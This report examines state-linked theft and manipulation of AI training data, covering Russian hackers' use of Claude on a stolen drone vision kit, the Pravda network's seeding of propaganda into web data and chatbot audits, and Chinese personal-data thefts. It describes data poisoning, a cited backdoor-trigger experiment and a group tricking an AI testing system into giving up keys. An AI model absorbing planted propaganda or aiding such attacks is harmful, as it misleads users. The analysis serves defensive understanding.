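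The group's most frequent targets were Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats, followed by companies that supply drone technology. It copied the mailboxes of at least two drone component makers, targeted a military drone manufacturer and stole a complete software development kit for a drone vision system. Such a kit contains the code and instructions engineers need to build the system into their own products. The hackers then spent several days using Claude to take the software apart, according to Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*. They worked out the system's design, parts and suppliers, and learned about a product the maker had not announced.

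| What the group obtained | Probable use | Value as training data |
|---|---|---|
| The drone vision kit | Copying the system or finding ways to defeat it | Low, unless it included sample images |
| Mailboxes of drone component makers | Learning about designs, suppliers and customers | Low |
| Email from at least eight other organisations | Diplomatic and military intelligence | Low |
| More than 300,000 identity records from a North African government body | Identifying people | Low |
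| Access to live camera streams | Watching people and places | Some, if the group recorded and labelled the video |

Anthropic doesn't mention labelled images or other training data among the stolen material. The vision software kit comes closest, because such software often includes a trained model. A thief could run that model to find out which vehicles it recognises and which camouflage works against it, but would not get the images used to train it. The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026) accurately calls the stolen material "military drone technology".

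The hackers spent days on the vision system, which is good evidence that they wanted it and had not just picked it up in a bulk theft. Anthropic also thinks they were particularly interested in software for controlling military drones and for machine vision. Anthropic doesn't name the kit's maker or the maker's country, so the case can't be counted as a theft from an American AI company.

### Microsoft's email and source code

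Midnight Blizzard has broken into Microsoft, a large American AI developer, more than once. In the SolarWinds hacks of 2020, which spread through updates to widely used network software, the group viewed some of Microsoft's source code. In late November 2023 it guessed the password of an old test account and used the account's permissions to read a small share of the company's email, from the mailboxes of senior executives and staff in cybersecurity, legal and other departments. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024 and announced it a week later (Microsoft, 2024).

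The hackers first searched for information about their own group, Midnight Blizzard, presumably to find out how much Microsoft knew about them. That is a normal concern for a spy service and has nothing to do with AI. Microsoft said in January that it had no evidence that the hackers had accessed source code, AI systems or customers' systems.

In a March update, Microsoft (2024) said the group had used information from the stolen emails to get into some of the company's source code repositories and internal systems. Some of the emails contained passwords or keys that customers had shared with Microsoft, and the group was trying to use those too. In April, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said in its directive *ED 24-02* (2024) that the hackers had also taken correspondence between federal agencies and Microsoft.

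The March update didn't mention AI systems, so it neither repeated nor withdrew January's assurance about them. Source code can serve as training data for a model that writes programs, but a spy service has more obvious uses for it. The public record supports the claim that the attackers stole email and accessed some code, but not that they stole training data.

There appears to be no public report of a Russian state intrusion into a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or into a data supplier. But Russian-speaking criminals have attacked AI companies. Anthropic describes a group, GTG-50020, that had previously stolen data from hotel booking and financial technology platforms. It tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over access keys, then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The group said its goal was to use a Claude model that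 Anthropic had not yet released, and every attempt failed. Anthropic believes the group was motivated by money and doesn't link it to the Russian government.

### Why warnings name Russia

Warnings that name Russia alongside China are usually about hacking in general. The *Annual Threat Assessment* (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) lists China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware gangs as critical threats to American networks. It calls China the most active and persistent of them and describes Russia as a "persistent, advanced" threat. In its discussion of AI, however, it names only China as a rival.

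On 21 July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that the United States must do more to protect AI developers from foreign spies. In Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), China is the only country they accuse of wanting the technology.

A general warning can still reasonably include Russia. Midnight Blizzard got from one forgotten test account to the email of Microsoft's leaders and then to source code, and a group that can do this might also reach training data. But the breach is evidence of ability, not of attempts to take training data. Intelligence agencies may know of Russian attempts that they haven't disclosed, but Russia's inclusion in a list of hostile countries isn't evidence that they do.

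### Possible Russian motives

The motive with the most evidence is gathering intelligence about the war in Ukraine. GTG-20006 scanned the email and remote access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations and targeted the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior officials. Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard collects intelligence to support Russian foreign policy and that its objectives rarely change. An American AI company could be a useful target if Ukrainian officials or American diplomats use its products, because their conversations would be on its servers. Spies seeking those conversations would not need the company's training data.

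The group also stole and studied a machine vision system for drones, which is direct evidence of an interest in how such a system works. Both sides jam the radio signals that connect drones to their pilots. A drone that can recognise a vehicle for itself can keep following it after losing the signal, so better vision software has immediate military value. Russia may also want images to train its own system, but that is an inference.

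The argument from chip shortages is less direct. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced chips to Russia, and Nvidia closed its business there later that year. A developer with few chips has more reason to steal model weights or expert data than a huge collection of pretraining text it couldn't process.

Russia also has fewer companies that could use stolen data. Its best known developers are Sber, a state-controlled bank that makes the GigaChat models, and the search company Yandex. Both are capable of large projects. In 2022 Yandex released a model with 100 billion weights that it had trained for 65 days on 800 processors, similar to the equipment and time the Olmo team used. But the leading American developers now train on far larger systems. A Russian company can download a strong Chinese model for free, so it would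 gain most from small, specialised data sets that improve that model, such as rubrics for programming tasks or good examples in Russian. There appears to be no public evidence that Sber or Yandex has received stolen American data.

### Why battlefield video is valuable

Sanctions matter least for the models that drones carry. These have to run on small, cheap computers, and models that detect objects in video can have just a few million weights, thousands of times fewer than a large language model. A developer can train one on a single graphics card, but getting suitable pictures is harder.

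To make training data from drone video, a person draws a box around each vehicle in a frame and records what it is. The model learns to predict the boxes and names. Photographs from parades or the internet are a poor substitute for combat footage, where tanks may be under nets, half hidden by trees, on fire or visible only as a warm patch on a thermal camera. Interference also degrades the video. A country at peace can stage some of these conditions, but not at the scale of a war.

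In December 2024 Reuters reported that OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system that gathers video from drone crews, had collected two million hours of footage since 2022 and was adding five or six terabytes a day.

Labelling takes most of the work. If a team labelled one frame for every second of video and spent 30 seconds on each, one hour of video would have 3,600 frames to label and take 30 hours. The full two million hours would take 60 million hours of work. Nobody would label all of it, since much of it shows empty fields and many frames are almost identical. But labelling is slow enough that a thief would prefer a small labelled collection to a much larger amount of raw video. The small collection would also be easier to copy, because an archive that grows by several terabytes a day probably comes to thousands of terabytes.

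Russia has its own drones and video, which limits what it would gain from stealing Ukraine's data. Ukrainian drones also mostly film Russian equipment, while Russia's weapons need to recognise Ukrainian equipment. The stolen data would still have some direct use, because both armies operate Soviet-designed vehicles and fight over the same ground. It would be more useful for defence, because Russian engineers could learn which vehicles and disguises Ukraine's models had been trained to recognise, then test new disguises against a model trained on the same data.

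The data also ages quickly. The U.S. Intelligence Community says each side in Ukraine develops new measures and countermeasures within weeks. Video taken in a single theft would therefore lose value faster than a stolen set of legal or medical questions, so a spy would probably prefer continuing access to the system that collects the video.

It is therefore plausible that Russia is interested in battlefield data, and the drone vision theft makes it more so. But no public report on GTG-20006 describes the theft of labelled combat video.

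### Putting data in: the Pravda network

There is more public evidence that pro-Russian groups want to add material to the data that AI models use than that they want to steal it. The main example is the Pravda network, a collection of websites named after the Russian word for "truth". It began in April 2022 and published 3.6 million articles in 2024 across about 150 domains, aimed at 49 countries, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries*. The sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

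The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suggested in February 2025 that the network's articles were meant for chatbots more than for people, a tactic it calls "LLM grooming". One reason to think so is that the network has few readers, with The Decoder citing an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of its sites. Another is that John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist who lives in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that people around the Russian government have discussed the idea, but not that the government runs the network for this purpose. The copied articles might also be meant to raise the sites in search results or to impress whoever pays for the network.

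Propaganda can reach a chatbot's answers through the training data, which affects the model's weights, or through a web search the chatbot runs while answering a question. Propaganda found in a search doesn't change the weights, and the operator can simply block the site. Most of the tests measure propaganda from searches or can't separate it from propaganda in the training data.

### Do chatbots repeat it?

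An audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, made this claim widely known. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The audit tested the chatbots on 15 false stories, which they debunked in about 48% of answers. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve, meaning the results of web searches. Euromaidan Press described this as "training data" instead.

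*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes the audit on the grounds that NewsGuard didn't publish all its prompts or its rules for scoring answers, chose obscure questions, and didn't separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. In April 2025, its researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok several times each, from Britain and Switzerland. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used it to support a false claim.

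Almost all the citations appeared in answers to very specific questions on which reliable sites had published little, such as questions about alleged biological laboratories. The researchers call such a gap a data void and conclude that data voids explain the citations better than grooming does. The two explanations are compatible, however, because someone who wanted to influence chatbots would do well to publish on subjects that nobody else covers. The low percentages are stronger evidence that the effect is small, although 13 prompts are too few to settle it.

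NewsGuard replies in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that it uses leading and malicious prompts on purpose, because some real users have an agenda. This is a fair reason to include them, but the 33% therefore doesn't measure how often an ordinary user sees Russian propaganda.

Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, tested four chatbots with 300 queries about the war in five languages. Russian state-attributed sources appeared more often when the wording was loaded, rising from 11% of answers to neutral questions to 18% for biased ones and 24% when the user demanded evidence for a fixed opinion. Only two links across all the answers led to the Pravda network. These figures can't be compared directly with NewsGuard's, because citing a source isn't the same as endorsing it.

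Later tests also give mixed results. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes a study in which the British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims from a different source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation is a fake human rights group under EU and US sanctions. The models rejected or debunked the claims in 52% of answers. In 16.6%, they treated the group's material as credible in a way that could serve its propaganda. But some of the models were old or small, and OpenAI said its model in the study had never been part of the public ChatGPT and had since been retired.

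The most recent test had more reassuring results. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers in July asked six popular chatbots 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than ordinary search engines. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than both. NewsGuard helped design the test, so a critic's choice of questions can't explain the better result. However, the false stories had all appeared since December 2025, so many were probably too new to be in the models' training data, and the test mostly measured how well chatbots judge what they find online.

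### Evidence from training data itself

For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, searched Common Crawl, the web archive from which the Olmo team took most of its pretraining text. It found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Each monthly release of the archive has roughly two billion items, so even if one release contained all the Pravda pages, they would make up only about one in 50,000 items.

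A page in the Common Crawl archive also has to pass a developer's filters before it is used for training. To test whether any had, DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 the opening sentence of an article and let it continue. The model reproduced a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about Ukrainian "biolabs" almost word for word, which is strong evidence that the article was in its training data. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The same method recovered nothing from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although the archive held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites.

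DFRLab couldn't run this test on the Pravda network, because Llama's training data ends in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer. Its prediction that the pages "will almost certainly skew" future models is therefore stronger than its evidence. DFRLab also cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to make models produce nonsense after a trigger phrase. Changing a model's answers about the war is probably harder, because many other documents contradict the planted ones.

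Some developers already filter for this material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers removed the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from its training data, and filtered Russian-language text by topic. They believe they were the first to do this. However, blocking listed sites misses a lot. For *SWARM* (2026), Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues asked trained readers to check 2,183 search results in nine languages. They found that a list of banned sites missed most of the pages supporting Russian propaganda, because many were on mainstream sites. Using language models to classify each page by its content worked better, but the best model scored only 0.73 on a measure that combines missed pages and false alarms, where 1 is perfect.

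## Stolen personal records and the claim that they train Chinese AI

Years before the dispute over distillation began, American officials accused China of stealing personal records, such as the names, identity numbers and hotel bookings of millions of Americans, for use in AI. In February 2020 the US government announced charges against four members of the Chinese army over a theft from the credit-reporting company Equifax. Attorney General William Barr said in *Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members of China’s Military* that such thefts "can feed China's development of artificial intelligence tools" and help its intelligence services choose targets.

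"Feed" could mean that engineers train a model on the records, or that analysts use a finished program to search them for a particular person. In the second case, the program may well be AI, but the records are not training data.

### The thefts that officials cite

Barr blamed China for four large thefts. Most of the totals below come from *Statement of William R. Evanina* (2021), written for a Senate committee. Evanina had recently headed the US government's counterintelligence centre and was then running a consultancy.

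| Victim | What the hackers took | When | Charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps files on federal employees | About 21 million records, many from security clearance checks | Disclosed in 2015 | Apparently none made public |
| Anthem, a health insurer | About 80 million people's records | Disclosed in 2015 | Two members of a hacking group in China, in 2019; prosecutors didn't allege that they worked for the state |
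| Marriott, a hotel company | Up to 500 million guests' records, which Marriott later revised to at most 383 million | 2014 to 2018 | Apparently none made public |
| Equifax | Nearly 150 million people's records | 2017 | Four members of the Chinese army, in 2020 |

The Equifax case has the most detailed public accusation. Prosecutors allege that the hackers got in through a flaw in the company's consumer dispute website and spent weeks exploring the network. The hackers then allegedly copied names, birth dates and Social Security numbers, at least 10 million driver's licence numbers, and the designs of the company's databases. The charges concern hacking, fraud and economic espionage. Barr mentioned AI in his speech, as a possible use of the data.

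When the government announced the charges, the FBI's deputy director said there was no indication that anyone had used the stolen information, according to Northwest Public Broadcasting's *Chinese Hackers Charged In Alleged Cyber-Theft Of 145 Million Americans' Data*. Ordinary criminals would probably have sold the identities for fraud within two and a half years, so the lack of any sign of use is consistent with a state's involvement. It doesn't show what the state wanted the records for, because victims wouldn't notice if their data were used for intelligence or to train AI.

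Evanina told the senators that China seeks data "to drive artificial intelligence" and for research, military and economic goals. He also estimated, without citing a source, that China had stolen all the personal data of 80% of American adults. His description of the Equifax theft is a reason to treat that estimate with caution. He said the theft covered every American adult, but 145 million people would be less than 60% of the country's adults in 2017, who numbered about 250 million. He also said that China had obtained "all their financial data", but Barr's list is mostly names and identifying numbers.

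### NPR and the Exchange hack

The best-known version of the claim came from NPR, the American public radio network, in August 2021. Its reporter Dina Temple-Raston had spent months investigating attacks on Microsoft's Exchange Server, which organisations use to run their own email. She concluded that the Chinese leadership ultimately wanted the data for AI, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Exchange server attacks may have been fuel for China's AI endeavors*.

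The argument relied on the choice of victims. Cyber Daily's *Data from Microsoft Exchange hack to fuel Chinese AI ambitions* (2021) quotes Temple-Raston's reasoning that theft from small and medium-sized businesses "doesn't immediately suggest espionage". Unnamed officials believed that China was assembling the data it needed to build world-class AI.

Kiersten Todt, who ran a non-profit that advises small companies on security, supported this view but told NPR, "We don't know what the Chinese are building". She argued that varied, well-organised data would be critical to its success. That is a fair point about AI in general, but it is not evidence of what the hackers did with the stolen email. Evanina was also a source for NPR. Cyber Daily quotes NPR as attributing the 80% estimate to "intelligence officials", while Windows Central traces it to a report by Evanina's consultancy. NPR's story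 and the Senate testimony are therefore not independent sources for the figure. Neither outlet's summary mentions a document, a witness or a model that connects the stolen email to AI training.

Later evidence weakens the inference drawn from who the victims were. Microsoft gave the name Hafnium to the hackers who first used the flaws, in January 2021. It now calls the group Silk Typhoon, which roughly corresponds to the group CrowdStrike calls MURKY PANDA. *China’s Covert Capabilities*, by SentinelLABS, the research team of an American security company, dates the start of indiscriminate attacks to 28 February, five days after Microsoft had privately warned some security firms. Other Chinese state-affiliated groups and criminals then began using the flaws on a huge scale, some of them to install ransomware. Attackers other than Hafnium may therefore have hacked many of the small businesses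 in NPR's argument.

An FBI official nevertheless attributes more than 12,700 compromised American organisations to Hafnium. The official may be counting the later attackers' victims, or Hafnium may have worked on a larger scale than SentinelLABS believes. Even if it did, the attackers may not have copied every organisation's email. They often left behind a web shell, a small program that let them return after the owner had fixed the flaw. Installing these automatically on every vulnerable server and looking for interesting victims later can take less work than choosing victims first.

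One of the alleged hackers is now in American custody. The Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy* announced in April 2026 that Xu Zewei had appeared in court in Houston. Prosecutors say his work was directed by officers of the Shanghai bureau of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service. His alleged victims in the Exchange campaign included a university and an international law firm. Xu and his associates searched the law firm's stolen email for information about American policymakers, using terms that included "Chinese sources", "MSS" and "HongKong".

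A counterintelligence officer looking for informants would have reason to search for those words, while someone assembling training text would have little. These allegations concern one hacker and one law firm, so they don't settle the purpose of the whole campaign, but they are more direct evidence of it than the size of the businesses affected.

### What the records could teach a model

Personal records are useful for matching, which means working out that entries in different databases describe the same person. Suppose an analyst has the hotel booking of an American woman and wants to find her among 150 million Equifax records. Before any comparison, the chance that a given record is hers is one in 150 million. Each detail that agrees raises the odds according to how rare it is:

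odds = (1 ÷ 150 million) × (1 ÷ p₁) × (1 ÷ p₂) × (1 ÷ p₃)

where each p is the share of people who have that detail. If about one person in 25,000 has her date of birth, one in 1,000 has her surname and one in 500 lives in her town, the odds come to roughly 83 to 1 that the record is hers. The sum assumes that the details are independent and free of errors. Real files contain misspellings, married names and old addresses, and a trained model can learn how much weight to give a partial agreement.

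Bulk theft would provide training data for such a model. OPM, Anthem and Equifax all held Social Security numbers, so an ordinary database lookup can identify many people who appear in more than one of the stolen collections. An engineer could use those confirmed matches as labelled examples to train a model to recognise the same person when details differ slightly, then use it on files without Social Security numbers, such as Marriott's. This is the most plausible way to train AI on the stolen records, and it would produce a specialised intelligence tool rather than a competitor to Claude.

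Analysts can also look for links between people, such as a shared address or several stays in the same hotel on the same nights. A program can find these links by counting matches and needs little or no training.

Predicting behaviour is harder, because a model has to learn from records of people whose behaviour is already known. To predict who will default on a loan, it needs records of people who defaulted and people who repaid, and a list of names and identity numbers doesn't show who did either. A model that predicted which officials would agree to spy for China would need many examples of officials who had agreed or refused. China probably has few such examples, though its own surveillance data could train models of more common behaviour.

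A general language model would gain almost nothing from training on stolen personal records. If each Equifax record were 40 tokens long, 150 million records would total 6 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the text that the Olmo team collected for pretraining. The records would also be poor training text, because a model learns grammar and facts from recurring patterns, and a Social Security number has almost no pattern. The model could predict the number only by memorising it, and might then output it to a user.

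The Exchange hack is a more plausible source of language training data than the Equifax theft, because email contains real negotiations, complaints and instructions. A developer would still have to separate the useful messages from spam and newsletters, and would risk exposing the theft if the model repeated a victim's private message.

### Spies, recruits and dissidents

Intelligence services have older uses for personal records than training AI. Joseph Lin (2026), in testimony to a US commission on relations with China, listed espionage, developing targets, trading access to networks, repressing critics abroad and preparing attacks on infrastructure. Matthew Pottinger (2021), a former White House official, testified at the same hearing as Evanina that the Chinese Communist Party compiles dossiers on millions of foreigners to influence, intimidate, reward and blackmail them.

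The OPM files include security clearance applications, in which applicants describe their relatives, debts, foreign contacts and past drug use. These details could help a recruiter decide whom to approach and how. The files could also help expose American intelligence officers abroad, who often pose as diplomats. Agencies such as the CIA keep their own personnel records, so if someone on an embassy's staff list is missing from OPM's files, a counterintelligence officer has a reason to look more closely.

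Stolen records can also help with the next intrusion. Windows Central mentions that the Exchange hackers probably used personal information from an earlier theft.

All of these purposes reward collecting as much as possible, so the size of a theft can't tell them apart. Other observations could.

| Purpose | Records it needs | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing spies | Personnel files and travel records | Searches for informants or intelligence agencies |
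| Recruiting or blackmailing people | Debts, family ties and secrets | Approaches that use details from the stolen files |
| Tracking dissidents | Mailboxes, phone records and addresses | Police orders that name particular critics |
| Training a matching model | Several collections that cover the same people | Files of confirmed pairs, or engineers' test results |
| Training a language model | Large amounts of varied text | Transfers to an AI developer, or a model that recites stolen messages |

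A buyer's interest in particular people is an especially useful sign that the records are meant for spying or policing rather than AI training. A spy or police officer needs the records of a specific person, such as an American official or an exiled critic, while a developer who wants examples of English or of typical consumers can use almost anyone's. The developer could also have bought many consumer records legally from data brokers, at least until a US rule restricted bulk transfers to China in 2025.

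### i-Soon's price list

The best evidence of what Chinese agencies buy from hackers comes from i-Soon, a Shanghai contractor. In February 2024, someone published more than 500 of its internal documents on GitHub. Security experts told Krebs on Security that they believed the material was genuine, and two of them suspected that a disgruntled employee had leaked it. The documents include chats, sales presentations and lists of the access and types of data that hackers gained in each intrusion, but not the stolen data itself. Clients sometimes supplied lists of targets, and in one chat a boss tells an employee that the university he broke into wasn't on the list.

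In March 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against eight i-Soon employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police. Prosecutors say i-Soon sold or tried to sell stolen data to at least 43 bureaus of the police and the Ministry of State Security. It carried out some intrusions on request and others on its own initiative, hoping to find a buyer. Its American targets included a religious organisation that had sent missionaries to China, news organisations and the New York State Assembly, where one member had been in contact with followers of a religious group banned in China. The FBI's *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks* (2025) says the agencies used i-Soon's information to suppress free speech and target groups they considered a threat.

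The alleged prices fit that purpose much better than AI training. i-Soon allegedly charged about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and a police bureau paying that much almost certainly wanted a particular person's email. An inbox with 20,000 messages of 200 words each would hold about 5 million tokens. At $10,000 per inbox, a collection the size of Olmo's pretraining text would cost about $12 billion, and most of that text was available from a free archive.

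The market also explains indiscriminate hacking better than NPR does. The Justice Department says contractors hack many targets to make money, then look for anything they can sell. In separate charges announced the same day, it accused two freelance hackers, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, of stealing and brokering data from technology companies, law firms, universities and health care systems. According to the FBI, Yin told an associate in 2013 that he hoped to buy a car with the proceeds of stolen American data. A hacker like Yin could steal the email of a family business in Ohio even if no one in Beijing wanted it.

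But only some of the two men's customers had connections to the Chinese government or military, and contractors sell other buyers the data that the state doesn't want. An AI developer could in principle be one of those buyers. Neither the leaked documents described by Krebs on Security nor the charges identify such a buyer or describe anyone training a model on i-Soon's data.

The trade has continued since the charges. In August 2026 the FBI linked break-ins at the Federal Reserve, the Senate and NASA to a private Chinese company that sold the stolen information to China's intelligence services, according to Semafor's *US blames Chinese company for NASA, DOJ hacks* (2026).

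### The Knownsec files

A later leak is somewhat more relevant to AI. In November 2025 someone briefly posted more than 12,000 documents from Knownsec, a Beijing security company that also works for the Chinese police and military. Catalin Cimpanu's *Another Chinese security firm has its data leaked* (2025) reports that they include a list of 80 organisations from which Knownsec collected data, allegedly including 95 gigabytes of Indian immigration records and three terabytes of call records from a South Korean phone company. Cimpanu called the leak "rather benign" compared with i-Soon's and said some of the data was the kind anyone can find on badly secured servers.

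Few people have the full set of leaked Knownsec documents, so most descriptions depend on a handful of analysts. DomainTools' *The Knownsec Leak* (2026) is based on images of only 65 documents. It describes an archive of breached records from many countries, with columns for names, phone numbers, identity numbers and passwords. DomainTools concludes that Knownsec could use the archive to find the person behind an internet address or email account, try that person's old passwords and write convincing phishing messages. The same kind of matching would make the OPM and Marriott files more useful together.

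DomainTools also writes that Knownsec's engineers build "deanonymization classifiers", programs that help identify anonymous users. Breached records that connect accounts to real names would be suitable training examples. But DomainTools doesn't say what data the classifiers were trained on, so it is only a reasonable guess that they were trained on stolen records.

The security company Resecurity obtained the full set of breached data. Its report, *Knownsec Data Breach*, describes a tool that maps who writes to whom in stolen email. It also describes a project for a police research institute on collecting and combining data about "network entities", and work on language models for the police. Resecurity doesn't connect the language models to the stolen collections. China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of any breach at Knownsec.

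The Knownsec files are evidence that a contractor gathered breached records in bulk and built tools to search and combine them, which fits the weakest reading of Barr's word "feed". They don't show that anyone trained a model on the records. The newest documents date from 2023, so they don't cover what Knownsec or its customers have done with the archive since Chinese developers began building much stronger models.

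## Why China would want American training data

The leaked files from i-Soon and Knownsec are good evidence of what Chinese police and spies buy, but not of what Chinese AI developers need. China's published plans are a better guide to those needs because they state which kinds of data officials consider scarce.

### Data in Chinese policy

In April 2020 the Chinese leadership made data a "factor of production", an input to the economy like land, labour, capital and technology. *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, traces the policies that followed. Under these policies, officials encourage companies and government offices to share, price and sell records they would otherwise keep to themselves.

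*Opinions of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council* (2022) sets out principles that separate the right to hold data from the rights to process it and to sell products made from it. In 2023 the government created the National Data Administration to promote the data economy. Since January 2024 Chinese companies have been able to record data as an asset on their balance sheets. By December 2025, 136 listed companies had recorded 3.8 billion yuan of data assets, according to USCC. That total, about $560 million, is less than Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026.

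China has a separate policy for data labelling. Its economic planning agency and three other government bodies set a target for the industry to grow by more than 20% a year by 2027 (National Development and Reform Commission, 2025). They want labelling "bases" in selected places and software for "chain-of-thought-based expert labeling", in which specialists write or check the steps of an argument. They also encourage Chinese companies to take on labelling work from abroad, which would give them legal access to some foreign customers' material.

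In April 2026, China's National Data Administration released a draft of the plan closest to what Mercor does. The draft *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026) proposed certifying and registering industry experts to help produce data for reasoning and reinforcement learning. It also called for data sets for planning complex tasks and for AI agents. The final version, released in June, covers 19 sectors and five newer fields, such as self-driving vehicles, according to Hoffman's *Databases Centralized for AI Development* (2026). Trivium China's *NDA's sectoral AI datasets plan gets less ambitious* (2026) describes it as a retreat from the draft, so some of the April proposals may not have become policy. The final plan still includes work on "annotation bottlenecks", according to a summary by People's Posts and Telecommunications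 News.

These plans are about producing and trading data in China. The 2022 principles require traded data to come from legitimate sources and call for a crackdown on the black market. These rules are weak evidence against a policy of theft, since a government that wanted its spies to steal data wouldn't say so publicly. China's official data exchanges verify buyers and sellers and log each sale, so they would be a poor place to sell stolen files. But in 2024 only about 20% of data transactions took place on the exchanges or were registered with them, so a seller could easily avoid them.

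### What China has and what it may lack

It is not obvious why anyone in China would steal more data if the country has as much as its officials say. A 2021 Chinese government plan, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, calls the country's data resources "extremely rich". American witnesses partly agree. Staheli (2026), in *Chinese Data Strategy and Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, told the USCC that China has a "structural data advantage" in face recognition, crowd behaviour, vehicle and drone tracking, and detailed consumer profiles. Chinese privacy rules restrict developers less in these areas, and the state can press companies, universities and defence organisations to pool their data.

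Factories are another strength because they produce training examples as they work. When a robot drops a part or an automated inspection misses a defect, the outcome serves as a label for the sensor readings that came before it. Staheli thinks competitors will struggle to match such data without using robots on a similar scale, but concedes that American organisations may have more or better data overall and find it harder to combine.

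Official totals are large but not very informative. The head of the National Data Administration reported more than 500 petabytes of "high-quality datasets" by September 2025. That is almost 14,000 times the size of the Olmo team's filtered web text, so most of it is probably video, scans and sensor readings. The total doesn't show how much expert data is included. China's public data also has quality problems. USCC reports that 85% of the data on open government platforms was incomplete in 2023 and that the exchanges often list duplicates.

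China's strengths in data also don't transfer well to other tasks. Footage of a million commuters can train a model to recognise faces but not to draft a merger agreement.

China's shortage of ordinary text is mostly a shortage of Chinese-language text. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) compares a free Chinese academic collection of 1.2 trillion tokens with the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3, which was released in the same month. The comparison exaggerates the gap between American and Chinese companies, because Alibaba and DeepSeek also have private collections. Chinese developers already train on English pages from Common Crawl, as American developers do, so they have little reason to steal them.

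China is more likely to be short of expert data. The best evidence is that Chinese developers reportedly spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. The size of China's own suppliers is harder to establish. USCC says that Baidu, the search company, has labelling centres employing thousands of people, and that estimates of China's whole data market exceed 200 billion yuan a year (about $30 billion). Neither figure separates expert data from cheaper labelling or from sales of other data, such as business records, so neither can be compared with Mercor's revenue.

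A Chinese developer that wants to sell its models to foreign businesses needs English-language material about American contracts, tax returns and insurance claims. China has plenty of doctors, lawyers and engineers who could write questions about their own work, but people who know these American documents and can write about them in English are harder to find there. Nobody appears to have published a measure of this gap, so any estimate of its size is a guess.

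Chinese developers can get reasoning traces from their own models. DeepSeek disclosed in early 2025 that its systems had generated about 168 billion tokens of output in 24 hours. At that rate, they would generate as much text in five weeks as the Olmo team collected for pretraining. DeepSeek would still want Claude's reasoning because its own models can't generate the reasoning of a better model.

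The same is true of code produced with AI agents. A useful record contains the task, every command and error, and the result of the final tests. Chinese developers can produce such records by running their own agents on public code, but if a task is too hard for those agents, the records will contain only failed attempts. Records from a stronger American agent would include successful ones.

Officials seem most worried about a shortage of data for robots and other systems that act in the physical world. A translator's note to the National Data Administration's draft describes data as a growing bottleneck, particularly for these systems. China has opened state-funded centres in Beijing, Shanghai and elsewhere where people train robots. A supplier of legal and medical questions would do little to ease this shortage.

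### What stolen data would be worth

Under China's accounting rules, a company first values its data at what it cost to produce. USCC points out that this can be far from what the data earns. A thief would have to consider more than production cost:

value = u × (C + T) − K − R

Here C is what the thief would otherwise spend to make or buy equivalent data, T is the value of having it sooner, u is the share of the stolen data that is usable, and K is the cost of sorting and cleaning the files. R is the expected loss from being caught, which is the chance of discovery multiplied by the resulting damage.

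C can be much lower than what the owner paid. Recorded Future notes that Google reportedly pays Reddit $60 million a year to use its users' posts. Part of that price is for legal permission, which a thief doesn't get. A developer willing to ignore Reddit's terms could collect many of the posts with a crawler, so C is the cost of doing that.

All the numbers in this table are assumptions to show how the calculation works, not estimates of any real theft. They are in millions of dollars, except for the usable share.

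| | Expert data | Pretraining collection | Military sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, cost of an equivalent | 10 | 5 | 200 |
| T, value of time saved | 5 | 2 | 100 |
| u, usable share | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| K, cleaning | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| R, expected cost of being caught | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Value | 2 | −1.6 | 20 |

The expert data in this example is 20,000 tasks that each took a specialist five hours at $100 an hour. The thief saves three months but can use only 30% of the tasks, because the others are too easy or too hard for its model. R is based on an assumed 5% chance of losing $40 million. The theft is worth $2 million before subtracting the cost of the break-in or, for a buyer, the price of the files. The theft would be worth nothing if fewer than one task in six were usable.

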